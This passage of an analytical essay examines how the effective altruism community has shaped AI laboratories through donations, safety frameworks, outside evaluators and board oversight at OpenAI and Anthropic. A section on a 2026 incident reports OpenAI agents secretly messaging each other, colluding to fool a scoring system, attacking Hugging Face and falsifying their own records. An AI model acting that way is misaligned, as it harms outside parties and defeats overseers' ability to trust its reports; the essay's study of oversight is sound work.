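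Many employees can't sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027. Some will then use a donor-advised fund, an account that gives donors an immediate tax deduction but lets them recommend grants later. Adam Nash, who runs a company that sells these accounts, expects people who work in AI to give quickly, because they already see what the technology is doing. He has an interest in thinking so, but the reason is plausible. Someone who believes the next few years will decide whether AI goes well has little reason to leave the money in an account for 20 years.

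Much of the money may go to causes other than AI safety:

- The Public Benefit Fund's first announced commitment is $200 million to study the effects of AI on workers.
- At least one founder will give to Trump Accounts, a savings scheme for American children, according to the US Treasury Secretary.
- Peter Singer hopes that the new donors will make a difference to extreme poverty, and GiveDirectly, which sends cash to poor households, has arranged a larger supply of mobile phones so that it can reach more of them.
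- Wild Animal Initiative, a charity that funds research on the welfare of wild animals, expects "quite a bit" of new support for animal advocacy.

TechCrunch's interviews with employees and institutions suggested that the money would probably go to AI safety research and groups linked to effective altruism. AI safety's share could still be small, because groups linked to EA include those that buy malaria nets or campaign for farmed chickens. Coefficient Giving also plans to fund work outside AI. In July 2026 it raised its commitment to GiveWell to $1 billion, partly because it expected more money for such work.

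There is also less evidence of EA among the staff than one might expect from the sums. The *Financial Times* found that more than 60 current and former employees had promised to give at least a tenth of their income through Giving What We Can, as Dagens PS reported. That is equivalent to roughly 1 per cent of Anthropic's staff of about 5,300, whereas about half take part in the matching scheme. Most of those who have pledged shares therefore haven't taken EA's best-known pledge. Some may agree with the movement without having signed anything, and others may like an offer that doubles or quadruples their gift to a school or a hospital.

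Even a small fraction would be a lot of money for a field of this size. McAleese's lists contain about 1,100 technical and policy staff. If each cost an illustrative $300,000 a year, the whole field would cost $330 million a year, and one per cent of $136 billion would cover that for about four years.

The field could not grow in proportion to the money, though. MATS's interviews with employers found a shortage of senior researchers who could supervise newcomers, and donations cannot quickly produce more of them. Kumar Garg, whose charity matches donors with scientific projects, told the Associated Press that spending large sums well is hard in philanthropy generally. The first few hundred million dollars would probably buy much more safety research than the next few hundred million. After that, the money might do more if spent on salaries high enough to draw engineers away from the laboratories,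 or on computing power for outside researchers.

### Neighbours and funding

The best evidence that location affects who gets funded is Open Philanthropy's grant to OpenAI. At the time, Karnofsky, Open Philanthropy's director, shared a house with two OpenAI researchers, Dario Amodei and Christiano, and was engaged to Daniela Amodei. He would not have been living with the two researchers if Open Philanthropy had been in New York.

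These ties must have made the partnership easier to arrange, but they may not have been necessary. In June 2015, Altman had already suggested Moskovitz as one of the five people to control OpenAI. Moskovitz had been part of Silicon Valley since Facebook's early days, so he and Altman could have agreed on a grant even if no other effective altruist had lived in California.

The early investments in Anthropic are evidence against a strong location effect. Tallinn, who lives in Estonia, led the first investment round, and Bankman-Fried, who ran FTX from the Bahamas, led the second. They may have heard about the company through mutual friends in the Bay Area, but people who invest at this scale travel a lot and hear about companies from many sources.

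GiveWell's history is mixed evidence that proximity matters. Its staff moved to San Francisco because they thought being near Good Ventures would help, but Good Ventures was already funding its recommended charities by then. This is the reverse of the order in Clancy's general finding, since the relationship began at a distance and proximity came later.

Being far from the Bay Area has not kept applicants from getting large grants either. Open Philanthropy, for example, has been a major funder of the Centre for the Governance of AI in Britain. Closeness can even count against an applicant, as when the Survival and Flourishing Fund's recommenders stand aside from Lightcone's applications because they are friends with its staff. Nobody seems to have published a comparison of how often similar applicants in Berkeley and elsewhere get funded. Without one, it seems most likely that location matters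 more for small or new projects, because funders have little to go on except what people say about the applicant, while they can judge an established organisation by its record from anywhere.

Location might matter more for the new money. Coefficient Giving employs staff to find and compare applicants, but a newly rich engineer at Anthropic does not. Cameron Meyer Shorb, who runs Wild Animal Initiative, expects that anyone who can get such people's phone numbers or email addresses will soon ask them for money. Someone with hundreds of requests may well listen to friends first, and many friends of Anthropic's staff live in San Francisco or Berkeley. Shorb has talked to a couple of employees but thinks relationships with the advisers who help donors plan their giving may matter more. If he is right, a charity in another city could do just as well by getting to know the advisers.

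### Taking money from a laboratory's shareholders

The obvious objection is that safety groups will go easy on Anthropic if their funders own its shares. This can happen without any threats, because a director with 30 salaries to pay can guess what the donors would dislike, and a donor who finds a group's criticism unfair can give to a different one next year.

Selling or transferring shares only partly solves the problem. Moskovitz and Tuna moved their Anthropic stake into a non-profit in 2025 so that they would not profit personally, a spokesperson told the *New York Times*. But a non-profit that holds the shares can still give more when Anthropic does well. The couple have not named the non-profit, so outsiders can't check which groups depend on its money.

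But at least one group has taken money from an Anthropic shareholder and still criticised the company. Tallinn, who led Anthropic's first round, is the main donor behind the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which supports Lightcone. Habryka, who runs Lightcone, has publicly blamed safety researchers, many of them now at Anthropic, for the arms race between AI companies. This case may not be typical, because Habryka is unusually outspoken and Tallinn may be more tolerant than most donors.

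The new wealth could make safety groups less dependent on any single funder, because thousands of employees would choose separately where to give. Until now, a group that fell out with Open Philanthropy had few other funders to turn to. Berger, who runs Coefficient Giving, said in July 2026 that he did not expect the organisation to play "an overwhelmingly dominant role". Shorb says that effective altruists have learned not to rely too heavily on one funder, a lesson they could have drawn from FTX.

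However, the new donors' wealth would all come from the same company. If Anthropic's shares collapsed, its founders, its employees, the Public Benefit Fund and possibly Moskovitz's non-profit would all have less to give at once. A charity with 200 donors from Anthropic could withstand losing one who was angry with it, but a bad year for Anthropic could reduce what all of them give. The charity can protect itself by selling donated shares as soon as it gets them and by asking for several years' money in advance. It can also refuse money from laboratory staff, which is easier for a group with other funding, such as the publicly funded UK AI Security Institute.

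The donors' financial interest probably affects which ideas get funded more than how politely people write about Anthropic. A donor whose wealth is mostly in Anthropic shares can happily fund research that makes Claude more reliable, since it may also make Claude easier to sell. But if the donor funded a campaign to halt frontier development and it succeeded, their remaining shares could lose most of their value. Some donors would fund one anyway. Dario Amodei has argued for a slowdown while owning a large part of the company, although a slowdown that also bound its rivals might hurt Anthropic much less than stopping alone.

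## Safety frameworks and outside testing of models

Outsiders with no shares in Anthropic helped write its safety rules, whereas its early backers had too few votes to write them. In 2023 a small group in Berkeley proposed that developers say in advance which abilities would make a model too dangerous to build or release without better safeguards. Anthropic published a policy of this kind that September, and by early 2026 eleven other companies had one. These policies, usually called frontier safety frameworks, are the best-documented case of the effective altruism community changing what laboratories do.

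### A proposal from Berkeley

The group was ARC Evals, then part of the Alignment Research Center, which Christiano had founded after leaving OpenAI. In December 2023 it became an independent charity and renamed itself METR. In *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023), it listed what a good policy should settle:

- which test results would show that it had become unsafe to build stronger models;
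- which protective measures the developer needs in order to contain a catastrophe;
- how the developer will test its models so that it notices danger early;
- whether it is prepared to stop making models more capable until its safeguards catch up;
- how outsiders can check that it keeps its word, and how it may change the policy.

One of its examples was a model that could guide a would-be terrorist through making a biological weapon. The developer would have to ensure that no user, including its own staff, could get this help. If it couldn't, it would have to withhold the model even from its staff. It would also need security good enough to prevent theft of the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Until it had that security, it would have to stop developing further models with that ability.

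ARC Evals designed the idea to appeal to people who disagreed about AI. People who wanted a moratorium would get a pause if the tests found danger, while those who thought the worry premature could expect the tests to find nothing. The group did not think voluntary promises would be enough, but hoped regulators could copy them.

Anthropic published its *Responsible Scaling Policy* on 19 September 2023, a week before ARC Evals published its proposal, but Anthropic thanked ARC Evals at the time for "originating and spearheading" the framework that had inspired its approach. The document also credited Christiano and emerging government policy. Karnofsky later wrote in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) that he had worked with METR in 2023 to "develop and pitch the basic idea".

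The public acknowledgement was specific and both sides give the same account, so it was probably more than a courtesy. It is less clear what Anthropic would have done without the proposal. Its founders had left OpenAI partly over safety and would probably have written some policy anyway. ARC Evals more likely influenced the policy's form, in which test results trigger safeguards, and perhaps its timing.

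The effect of location is harder to find. By 2023, Christiano and Karnofsky, Dario Amodei's former housemates, could have got Anthropic to listen to them from another city. But the three had become close while living and working in and around San Francisco, so if location affected this decision, it did so mostly through friendships that were already several years old.

### How the idea spread

OpenAI published its Preparedness Framework in December 2023, and Google DeepMind followed with its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. Anthropic (2026) claims that its policy encouraged both companies to adopt something similar. The dates are consistent with this, but Anthropic gives no other evidence and stands to benefit from the credit.

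The British government's influence is a rival explanation. Michelle Donelan, its technology secretary, was already talking about responsible scaling when ARC Evals published its proposal. In October 2023 her department issued a list of good practices, and *Responsible Scaling*, by Anderson-Samways, Ee and colleagues, assessed Anthropic's policy against it. In *Responsible Capability Scaling*, Anthropic said it was "heartened" that the British government supported the idea. A company that expected governments to ask for such a policy had a reason to write one whatever its competitors did.

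Christiano sat on the advisory board of the British government's AI taskforce, so some of what the government told laboratories may have come from the effective altruism community in Berkeley. If so, the community influenced laboratories indirectly, through officials in London.

Governments clearly had more influence over the next step. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised the British and South Korean governments that they would publish frameworks before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. The companies included Meta, Elon Musk's xAI and the Chinese developer Zhipu, now called Z.ai. Meta published a framework and xAI published a draft as the deadline arrived. The timing suggests that they were keeping their promise to governments, and there is little sign that anyone in Berkeley persuaded them directly.

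One way for companies to comply with the European Union's AI law is to follow its code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, which includes having a safety framework. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish one. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, describe the companies' frameworks as a foundation for these rules. Karnofsky agrees that much of the most promising regulation amounts to requiring such a policy. But he doesn't think any government has come close to the more demanding step of requiring specific, ambitious safeguards, or a pause in certain circumstances.

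The idea also came with a particular view of which harms matter. Silva (2026), in *Whose Safety?*, points out that companies' frameworks mostly cover chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control over AI. Most have no threshold at which racial discrimination by a model would force the developer to act. Silva names two exceptions. The chipmaker NVIDIA sends cases of large-scale unlawful discrimination to an ethics committee, and the Canadian developer Cohere's framework covers discriminatory results from ordinary use.

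Silva blames this gap on the roots of AI safety in eugenics and on companies writing the rules without consulting the public. The gap is easier to establish than its link to eugenics, because ARC Evals was trying to prevent sudden catastrophes, and that aim alone could explain its choice of thresholds. But Silva's point about consultation holds. A few people who already agreed about the main danger wrote the first version, and later authors largely kept their list.

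### What the policy changed inside Anthropic

Anthropic's use of ASL-3, a set of stricter safeguards in its safety framework, is the best evidence that the framework led the company to do something it would not have done anyway. Anthropic activated the safeguards in May 2025, when it could no longer make a good case that its newest model would be of little help to a novice trying to make a chemical or biological weapon.

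The safeguards include classifiers, separate systems that check users' requests and the model's answers and block dangerous material. They make it much harder to use a jailbreak, a prompt that tricks a model into ignoring its rules. Karnofsky believes that Anthropic's models would not have become so resistant to jailbreaks on these topics without something like the policy. Researchers prioritized the classifiers because of pressure from the policy. Many departments then had to cooperate, for example to run the classifiers cheaply, deal with customers whose harmless requests the classifiers blocked, and decide who could have an exemption. Staff who might have ignored another team's project could see that the company had publicly committed to this one.

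The effect on security was more mixed. The policy led Anthropic to work hard to limit how fast data can leave its systems, which makes it harder to steal something as large as a model's weights. Karnofsky thinks this was a reasonable bet, but worries that it drew attention from many small, unglamorous improvements that would have protected the company against more kinds of attack. He isn't even sure that resistance to jailbreaks was worth the effort.

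Karnofsky's doubts make his account more believable, because he helped invent the policy and was paid to work on it, which might have led him to exaggerate its benefits. If he is right, people in the community caused a large company to spend time and money on safeguards it would otherwise have neglected. It is still unclear whether the same effort would have reduced risk more elsewhere.

### Giving up the promise to pause

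Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still included a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that promise. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told *Time* that unilateral commitments no longer made sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". According to Slashdot's *Anthropic Drops Flagship Safety Pledge*, which relayed the interview, Dario Amodei and the board approved the change unanimously.

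Anthropic gave three reasons. It had found it much harder than it expected to tell whether a model had crossed a threshold. Governments had become more interested in competitiveness than in safety. And it thought no company acting alone could achieve some of the safeguards for later models. It cited a report by the research organisation RAND, which found that protecting a model's weights against the most capable states was not currently possible and would probably need help from national security agencies.

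The difficulty with thresholds undermines the original design. ARC Evals had assumed that tests would show when a model became dangerous, and that this evidence would persuade governments to act. In practice, a company could be unable to show that a model was safe and still be far from showing that it was dangerous. More than nine months after Anthropic turned on its ASL-3 safeguards, and after a costly randomised trial, Karnofsky said there was still no compelling evidence that the risk was high. A company that stopped work during such a period would probably seem to be raising a false alarm.

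Karnofsky also thought the promise was distorting Anthropic's judgement. If its staff concluded that a model had reached one of the higher thresholds, the company might have to halt development, perhaps for years, so everyone had a reason to conclude otherwise. He did not think the company had made any unreasonable decisions so far, but he had felt the pressure.

The new version keeps the existing safeguards and adds a public list of safety goals and a risk report every three to six months. The report also covers models used only inside the company if they pose significant extra risk. Anthropic says it will make a significant effort to match a competitor's safeguard if it is more effective and costs about the same. Williams and Freund, in an analysis published by the Centre for the Governance of AI in Britain, point out that Anthropic used to begin with strong safeguards for future models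 and could weaken them if its competitors did not keep up. It now begins with weaker ones and will strengthen them if competitors strengthen theirs or if it has a clear lead.

This matters if other companies copy the rule. Three companies that each wait for the other two to move first could all stay at the lower level, even if each would prefer that all of them be more careful. The old rule would have kept them at the higher level until one of them dropped to the lower one. Karnofsky rejects this framing. He thinks some companies close to the frontier would treat a rival's pause as an opportunity, so Anthropic would fall behind without making anyone more careful. The disagreement is therefore largely about what competitors want, and Karnofsky declines to say which companies he has in mind.

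Critics were angrier about the broken promise than about the new rules. One reader of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* on LessWrong argued that a company has not committed to pausing if it can change the commitment whenever it likes. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Zvi Mowshowitz read the new version as replacing hard commitments with arguments that seem reasonable to Anthropic, though he preferred that the company retreat openly rather than silently.

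Anthropic's defenders point out that the promise was always conditional. ARC Evals had suggested in 2023 that a developer might carry on if others were racing ahead and it had tried everything else, including intensive lobbying for regulation. Anthropic's first policy allowed an exception only in an extreme emergency, such as a reckless competitor about to cause a catastrophe. The second version broadened the exception to cover any competitor about to pass a threshold without equivalent safeguards. Williams and Freund accept this history but say Anthropic let people believe the promise was binding. They were critical at first but came to view the new version more favourably, mainly because the published goals and risk reports make the company more open. Losing the promise worried them less than it worried others, partly because they had never thought Anthropic was likely to pause.

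Anthropic had also missed a smaller promise, made in 2023, to write the safeguards for the next level, ASL-4, before any of its models reached ASL-3. *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, pointed this out in 2025, when ASL-3 came into force. In February 2026 Anthropic still described the higher levels as largely undefined. This failure is harder to blame on competitors, since a company can write a standard without slowing down.

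The community had never agreed about the policies. In October 2023 an Anthropic employee who had previously worked at MIRI wrote *RSPs are pauses done right*. *Responsible Scaling Policies*, a LessWrong topic page that elifland (2023) wrote that month, lists this post alongside another titled *Responsible Scaling Policies Are Risk Management Done Wrong*. Karnofsky says that a voluntary pause was never one of the policies' main goals, which must have surprised some of the people who had defended them as a way to bring one about.

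The same man helped bring the policy to Anthropic by pitching it from outside in 2023, and as an employee in 2026 he led the rewrite that removed its best-known promise. The community had influence both times, but in 2026 it came through a member who worked at the company, and critics on the community's forums could only object afterwards. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has kept changing since then and had reached version 3.4 by 8 July, with four revisions in less than five months, whereas the first version lasted more than a year.

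### What outside evaluators can see and say

A company that writes its own safety rules and tests its own models may judge itself too leniently. Outside evaluators can correct this only if the company gives them access.

METR takes no payment from developers for its independent assessments, though it accepts free use of their models for its experiments. Refusing payment removes the simplest conflict of interest, but METR still depends on the companies for access. It can't test an unreleased model that a developer won't share, and a developer that disliked its last report doesn't have to invite it back.

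Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) provides for outside reviewers who would read the company's risk reports with few or no redactions and comment publicly on them. The company selects these reviewers, who must be free of major conflicts of interest. Such reviewers may be hard to find in a field where many experts have friends, former colleagues or donors at Anthropic. According to Williams and Freund, the company has to commission a review only if a model is extremely capable and the risk report has significant redactions. They also think Anthropic could do more to help suitable review organisations get started. Reviewers can't stop the company from releasing a model, though their comments can embarrass it.

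### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its AI agents could exploit software flaws when the agents broke out of the test and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research to investigate the agents' behaviour, which was the most serious trial of outside access so far. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) published the results on 26 August in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*.

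The investigators found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep apart, had discovered a way to leave each other messages in a shared software store. The agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI had unintentionally given many of the agents tasks that were impossible to complete as intended. The agents worked together on ways to fool the automated scoring system, and seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how that system worked. Some also worked out how to falsify parts of their own records, and the investigators found small falsifications in roughly 7 per cent of the transcripts they examined.

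Until then, people outside OpenAI had thought that one or two agents were responsible for the attack, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026). OpenAI released its own report on the same day, so it is unclear how much the public would have learned without METR and Redwood. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, noted that OpenAI had still not disclosed everything.

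The terms of the investigation show how much an evaluator depends on its host:

| Question | What METR and Redwood had |
|---|---|
| Time | Six days at OpenAI's offices, in three visits |
| Payment | None, but about $400,000 worth of free model use |
| Records | About 1,300 agent transcripts and the main message board |
| Staff | In-depth conversations with nine researchers |
| The main model involved | No access |
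| Scope | Seven questions about the agents' behaviour |
| Publication | OpenAI could remove any non-public information |

The agreed scope excluded several questions that outsiders might most want answered, including how the behaviour arose in training, how well OpenAI's safeguards worked and whether its planned remedies were adequate. The investigators had far too much material to read, so they handed much of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that accounted for about 5 per cent of the agents in the attack. They warned that the model had made mistakes and tended to adopt the point of view of the agents it was studying, and they could not rule out that it had misled them.

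OpenAI was nonetheless more open than it had to be. It had planned a single two-day visit, during which the investigators saw a limited set of transcripts chosen for signs of the break-in. When they pointed out the gaps, OpenAI invited them back twice and gave them a much fuller set. The investigators said that OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where they noted it.

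Wijk and colleagues also acknowledged that if they were too harsh, other companies might not invite anyone in after the next incident. They wrote that this concern had affected some of their decisions about drafting and redaction, but they stood by their conclusions. An investigator with a legal right of entry would not have faced this trade-off. One reader of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior* on LessWrong called the terms extremely restrictive and wanted the kind of access that the US National Transportation Safety Board has after a plane crash.

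METR and Redwood cannot have caused two of the responses to the attack, because both came before the investigators first arrived on 29 July. OpenAI's *Hugging Face model evaluation security incident* (2026) says the company had shut down the main model and restricted access to it by 28 July. *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* reports that two members of Congress introduced an AI Kill Switch Act that cited the attack on 23 July. Platformer's *The Hugging Face attack was worse than we thought* reports that OpenAI later announced changes to its research systems, testing and monitoring, and paused some of its training. The investigators had shared private reports with the company by the middle of August, so they may have influenced these later steps, but the attack was embarrassing and OpenAI would have had to respond to it anyway.

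Both investigating organisations are based in Berkeley, across the bay from OpenAI, which made it easy to return at short notice, twice within three weeks. But a London team could have flown in for six days of work, so their location probably mattered less than how well they were known. Few organisations had relevant experience, a reputation for discretion and staff whom OpenAI was willing to let read its agents' private reasoning.

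### Evaluators inside the company

According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR said a thorough investigation would require letting outsiders run every model involved, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data for earlier examples of the same behaviour. Ideally, the company would also retrain models without some of that data, to see whether it had caused the problem. METR and Redwood had much less access than this at OpenAI.

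In his September 2026 essay calling for a slowdown, Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to embedding outside evaluators in the company. Altman promised that OpenAI would match this. Evaluators who work there permanently would not have to wait for an invitation and could notice a problem before it became an incident. The value of these promises depends on whether the evaluators can publish without permission, who pays them, and whether anyone has to act on what they find. If the company still decides all three, the evaluators will have better access but little power.

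Embedding evaluators would make location matter more than it did for writing frameworks, because they would have to work in San Francisco every day. Groups in Berkeley could supply evaluators without anyone having to move, but those evaluators would also be the most likely to have friends, former housemates or future employers among the people they were checking. A government or a group in another city might find evaluators with fewer ties, though with daily contact they could soon befriend the staff.

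### Ties or location

Comparing laboratories can help to separate the effect of having ties to the community from the effect of being near it. Anthropic and OpenAI have had both ties and a Bay Area presence. Meta and xAI have offices in the Bay Area but comparatively few ties. Google DeepMind is led from London but has many ties, going back to its founders' meeting with Yudkowsky.

The Future of Life Institute, a charity concerned with catastrophic risks, grades developers on their safety practices. The table shows the grades from the December 2025 edition of its AI Safety Index.

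| | Many ties to the community | Few ties to the community |
|---|---|---|
| Led from the Bay Area | Anthropic (C+), OpenAI (C+) | Meta, xAI (both in the D range) |
| Led from elsewhere | Google DeepMind (C) | Z.ai, DeepSeek, Alibaba (all in the D range) |

The columns differ by about a whole grade or more, while the rows differ by a third of a grade at most. The dates of the first frameworks follow the same pattern. DeepMind published its first framework nine months before Meta and xAI did, though both were much closer to Berkeley. Meta also refused to sign the European code of practice in 2025, whereas Google signed it. On this evidence, ties matter much more than location.

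That evidence is weak, however. Even if ties had no effect, the three laboratories that have them would take the top three places among the five Western ones one time in ten, because there are ten ways to choose three laboratories from five. The five are also not independent, since they hire each other's staff and read each other's policies. And the comparison between cities depends entirely on DeepMind, whose parent company is based in Mountain View.

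Companies with ties to effective altruism also have other things in common that could explain their grades. DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic all had founders who expected very powerful AI and worried about it, and such people would both befriend the community and write safety policies. In 2023 these three were also further ahead than Meta and xAI, so they had more reason to prepare for dangerous models. xAI does not fit its column perfectly, because one of its advisers at launch was Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety in San Francisco.

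The grades may favour laboratories with ties to effective altruism. Tallinn, the early Anthropic investor, co-founded the Future of Life Institute, which publishes the index, and the index focuses heavily on catastrophic risk. Someone with Silva's priorities would design a different test and might rank the same companies differently.

The UK AI Security Institute offers better evidence that an evaluator does not need to be near a laboratory. In late 2024, it worked with its American counterpart to test new models from Anthropic and OpenAI before their release. As part of the British government, it has an authority that no charity in Berkeley can match. It does have ties to the community through Geoffrey Irving, who became its chief scientist after working at OpenAI and DeepMind. The institute also decided in 2024 to open an office in San Francisco, partly to be closer to the laboratories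 and to recruit there, which suggests that its managers valued being nearby even though they already had access.

The Chinese developers in the table have neither strong ties to the community nor significant offices in the Bay Area. Their low grades fit the idea that ties help, but they may also reflect how little these companies publish about their safety work, and differences between Chinese and Western regulation. The idea of a safety framework still reached China, partly through Z.ai's promise in Seoul. In July 2025 the Shanghai AI Laboratory published its own framework with Concordia AI, a Beijing organisation that works on AI safety. Both organisations could read the Californian examples online.

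## Whether boards, trusts or employees can restrain a laboratory

A laboratory's board of directors can dismiss the person who runs it, which an outside evaluator can't do, however embarrassing its findings. On 17 November 2023 OpenAI's board removed Sam Altman as chief executive, and two of the four directors who voted for this had ties to effective altruism. Altman had his job back within five days, and both of those directors lost their seats.

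### OpenAI's board in November 2023

At the time, a non-profit controlled OpenAI's commercial business. The non-profit's board could dismiss the chief executive, and its duty was to the mission of making general AI benefit humanity, not to investors. OpenAI had warned investors that it would be wise to see their money "in the spirit of a donation". Microsoft had committed about $13 billion but had no seat on the board.

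The board had six members. Altman, Brockman and Sutskever worked at the company, and Adam D'Angelo ran the question-and-answer site Quora. Helen Toner had worked at Open Philanthropy before moving to a Georgetown University research centre in Washington. She joined the board in 2021, the year Karnofsky gave up the seat that had come with the 2017 grant. Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur, had been a trustee of the charity that then housed the Centre for Effective Altruism.

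Three other directors had left earlier in 2023, and the six who remained could not agree on replacements. With six directors instead of nine, removing Altman took four votes instead of five, so Toner and McCauley needed both Sutskever and D'Angelo.

Events then moved quickly:

- On Friday 17 November the board told Altman he was out and announced that he had not been "consistently candid" with it. Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, became interim chief executive. Brockman lost the chairmanship and resigned.
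- Over the weekend, executives pressed the board to bring Altman back. During the crisis he asked Murati whether things were moving in a good or a bad direction, and she replied "Sam this is very bad", according to Fortune (2026). On Sunday the board replaced her with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the video site Twitch.
- On Monday Microsoft said it was hiring Altman and Brockman. *Mira Murati’s deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman’s ouster* puts the number of employees who threatened to follow them at over 750, out of roughly 770.
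- Late on Tuesday the board gave way. D'Angelo kept his seat, while Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board.

Much of the detail comes from a lawsuit that Musk brought in 2024, accusing Altman and OpenAI of betraying the non-profit's mission. The case went to trial in Oakland in spring 2026. Musk's lawyers used the former directors' testimony to attack Altman's credibility, according to Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026).

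### Whether safety was the reason

The board's announcement did not mention any danger from a model. Shear wrote that week that the board had not removed Altman over a specific disagreement about safety. In March 2024 OpenAI published a summary of a review by a law firm, which attributed the removal to a breakdown in trust and not to concern about product safety or the pace of development. But OpenAI had commissioned the review and did not publish the full report, and Altman was running the company again by then. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, testified that he "never got clarity" about Altman's alleged lack of candour, and he called the board's conduct "amateur city", according to *Ilya Sutskever Stands by His Role in Sam Altman’s OpenAI Ouster*.

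Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* reported that Sutskever had worried about Altman's leadership for about a year before the vote. According to the *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*, he wrote the independent directors a 52-page document in which he accused Altman of a consistent pattern of lying and of setting executives against each other. Many of the screenshots in it came from Murati. She told the court by video that Altman had undermined her and did not always tell the truth.

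At the trial, Sutskever said this conduct was "not conducive to any grand goal", including the creation of safe general AI, 93.5 The Lloyd reported. Some of the alleged untruths were also about safety. Keach Hagey writes in *The Optimist* (2025) that Altman told the board a joint safety panel with Microsoft had approved three changes to GPT-4. When Toner asked for the paperwork, she found that the panel had approved only one.

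The two explanations are compatible. The directors had stopped believing what their chief executive told them, and a board can't oversee safety without information it trusts. They do not seem to have been reacting to a dangerous model. Every witness had something to protect, and Sutskever still held a financial stake in OpenAI. But he and Murati put their complaints in writing before anyone had sued, so it is unlikely that they invented them for the trial.

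The effective altruist community probably made the removal possible, but calling it an effective altruist coup would be misleading. Half of the votes came from directors with clear ties to the movement, one of whom had in effect succeeded Karnofsky. The other half came from directors without clear ties, and the main evidence came from two senior executives.

### Why the right to dismiss failed

A board's power to dismiss a chief executive does little to restrain a laboratory if the staff and computing power can go with him. OpenAI's board controlled the company's name, contracts and models, but Microsoft owned the data centres and had a licence to much of the technology. California bars most non-compete agreements, so the staff could leave for a competitor at once. Together, Microsoft and the staff could have rebuilt most of the laboratory inside a company with no non-profit board.

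The staff also stood to lose money. They were about to sell some of their shares in a deal that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion, roughly three times its value that spring, and Altman's removal put the deal in doubt. Many were probably loyal to him as well. The board added to their opposition by giving them no examples of what he had done. Its best examples came from Murati and Sutskever, so it may have been protecting them. Murati privately supported the decision while talking to Altman about his return, and Sutskever signed the staff letter.

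The safety researchers did not save the board either. Jan Leike, who with Sutskever led OpenAI's work on controlling future systems, publicly called on the directors to resign. Since only about 20 employees did not sign the letter, many who had joined because they feared AI must have sided with Altman. They may have thought an intact OpenAI under a man they distrusted would do more for safety than a weakened one.

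In his deposition, Sutskever recalled that on the Saturday the directors also discussed a merger in which Anthropic's leaders would take over OpenAI. He was unhappy about the idea and remembered Toner as the most supportive. The talks ended over practical obstacles that Anthropic raised. This is one man's memory of a hectic weekend, but if it is right, people close to effective altruism nearly ended up running both laboratories.

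By Dahl's test, which compares what happened with what would have happened without the vote, the vote failed to change who was running OpenAI a week later. Altman was in charge, and the community had lost the two people through whom it could see OpenAI's plans and vote on them. Living near OpenAI did not help the community, since Toner worked in Washington while Altman's supporters were in San Francisco and could organise over a single weekend.

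### OpenAI's structure since 2025

OpenAI later proposed to end the non-profit's control. It dropped that part of the plan in May 2025, after talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware. Former employees and other critics had asked both officials to intervene in a letter organised by Page Hedley, a former policy adviser at OpenAI.

In October 2025, OpenAI turned its commercial arm into a public benefit corporation, whose directors must balance a stated public purpose against shareholders' returns. The non-profit became the OpenAI Foundation and received about 26 per cent of the shares, while Microsoft had about 27 per cent. The Foundation kept the right to appoint and remove all the company's directors, so its control does not depend on the size of its stake.

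Delaware's attorney general published her terms for not objecting. Under them, the Foundation's safety committee can stop the release of a model, and the company's directors must consider only the mission, not shareholders' profits, on questions of safety and security.

On paper, OpenAI's new structure provides a stronger check than the board had in 2023. But when it began, nearly the same people, including Altman, sat on both the Foundation's board and the company's. The exception was Zico Kolter, a computer scientist who chairs the safety committee and sat only on the Foundation's board. To stop a release, he would have to persuade colleagues who also ran the business. Employees could still threaten to walk out, but state attorneys general can go to court over their agreement with OpenAI whatever the staff think. That makes them a more useful check than a board that could lose its staff.

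### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic set up a separate body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, to choose some of its directors. The five trustees have no financial stake in the company and select their own successors in consultation with Anthropic. The first five included Paul Christiano and Zachary Robinson, who now heads the Centre for Effective Altruism.

The original design of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust gave it a special class of shares and let it elect one of five directors at first, rising to three over time, according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023). By the company's flotation in November 2026, the Trust could elect four of seven directors, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026).

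NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* points out that the trustees can't dismiss Dario Amodei themselves. They would have to elect directors willing to do it, and could remove any of their four who refused. Those four directors could then outvote the other three. The founders' 50.1 per cent of the general vote does not count in elections for the Trust's four seats.

However, other people can override the Trust. The version that Anthropic described in 2023 let a large enough supermajority of shareholders change the Trust's powers without the trustees' consent. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) concludes from the 2026 prospectus that the founders and employees together can overrule the Trust. The prospectus gives employees a class of shares with voting rights only on certain matters, which fits this conclusion.

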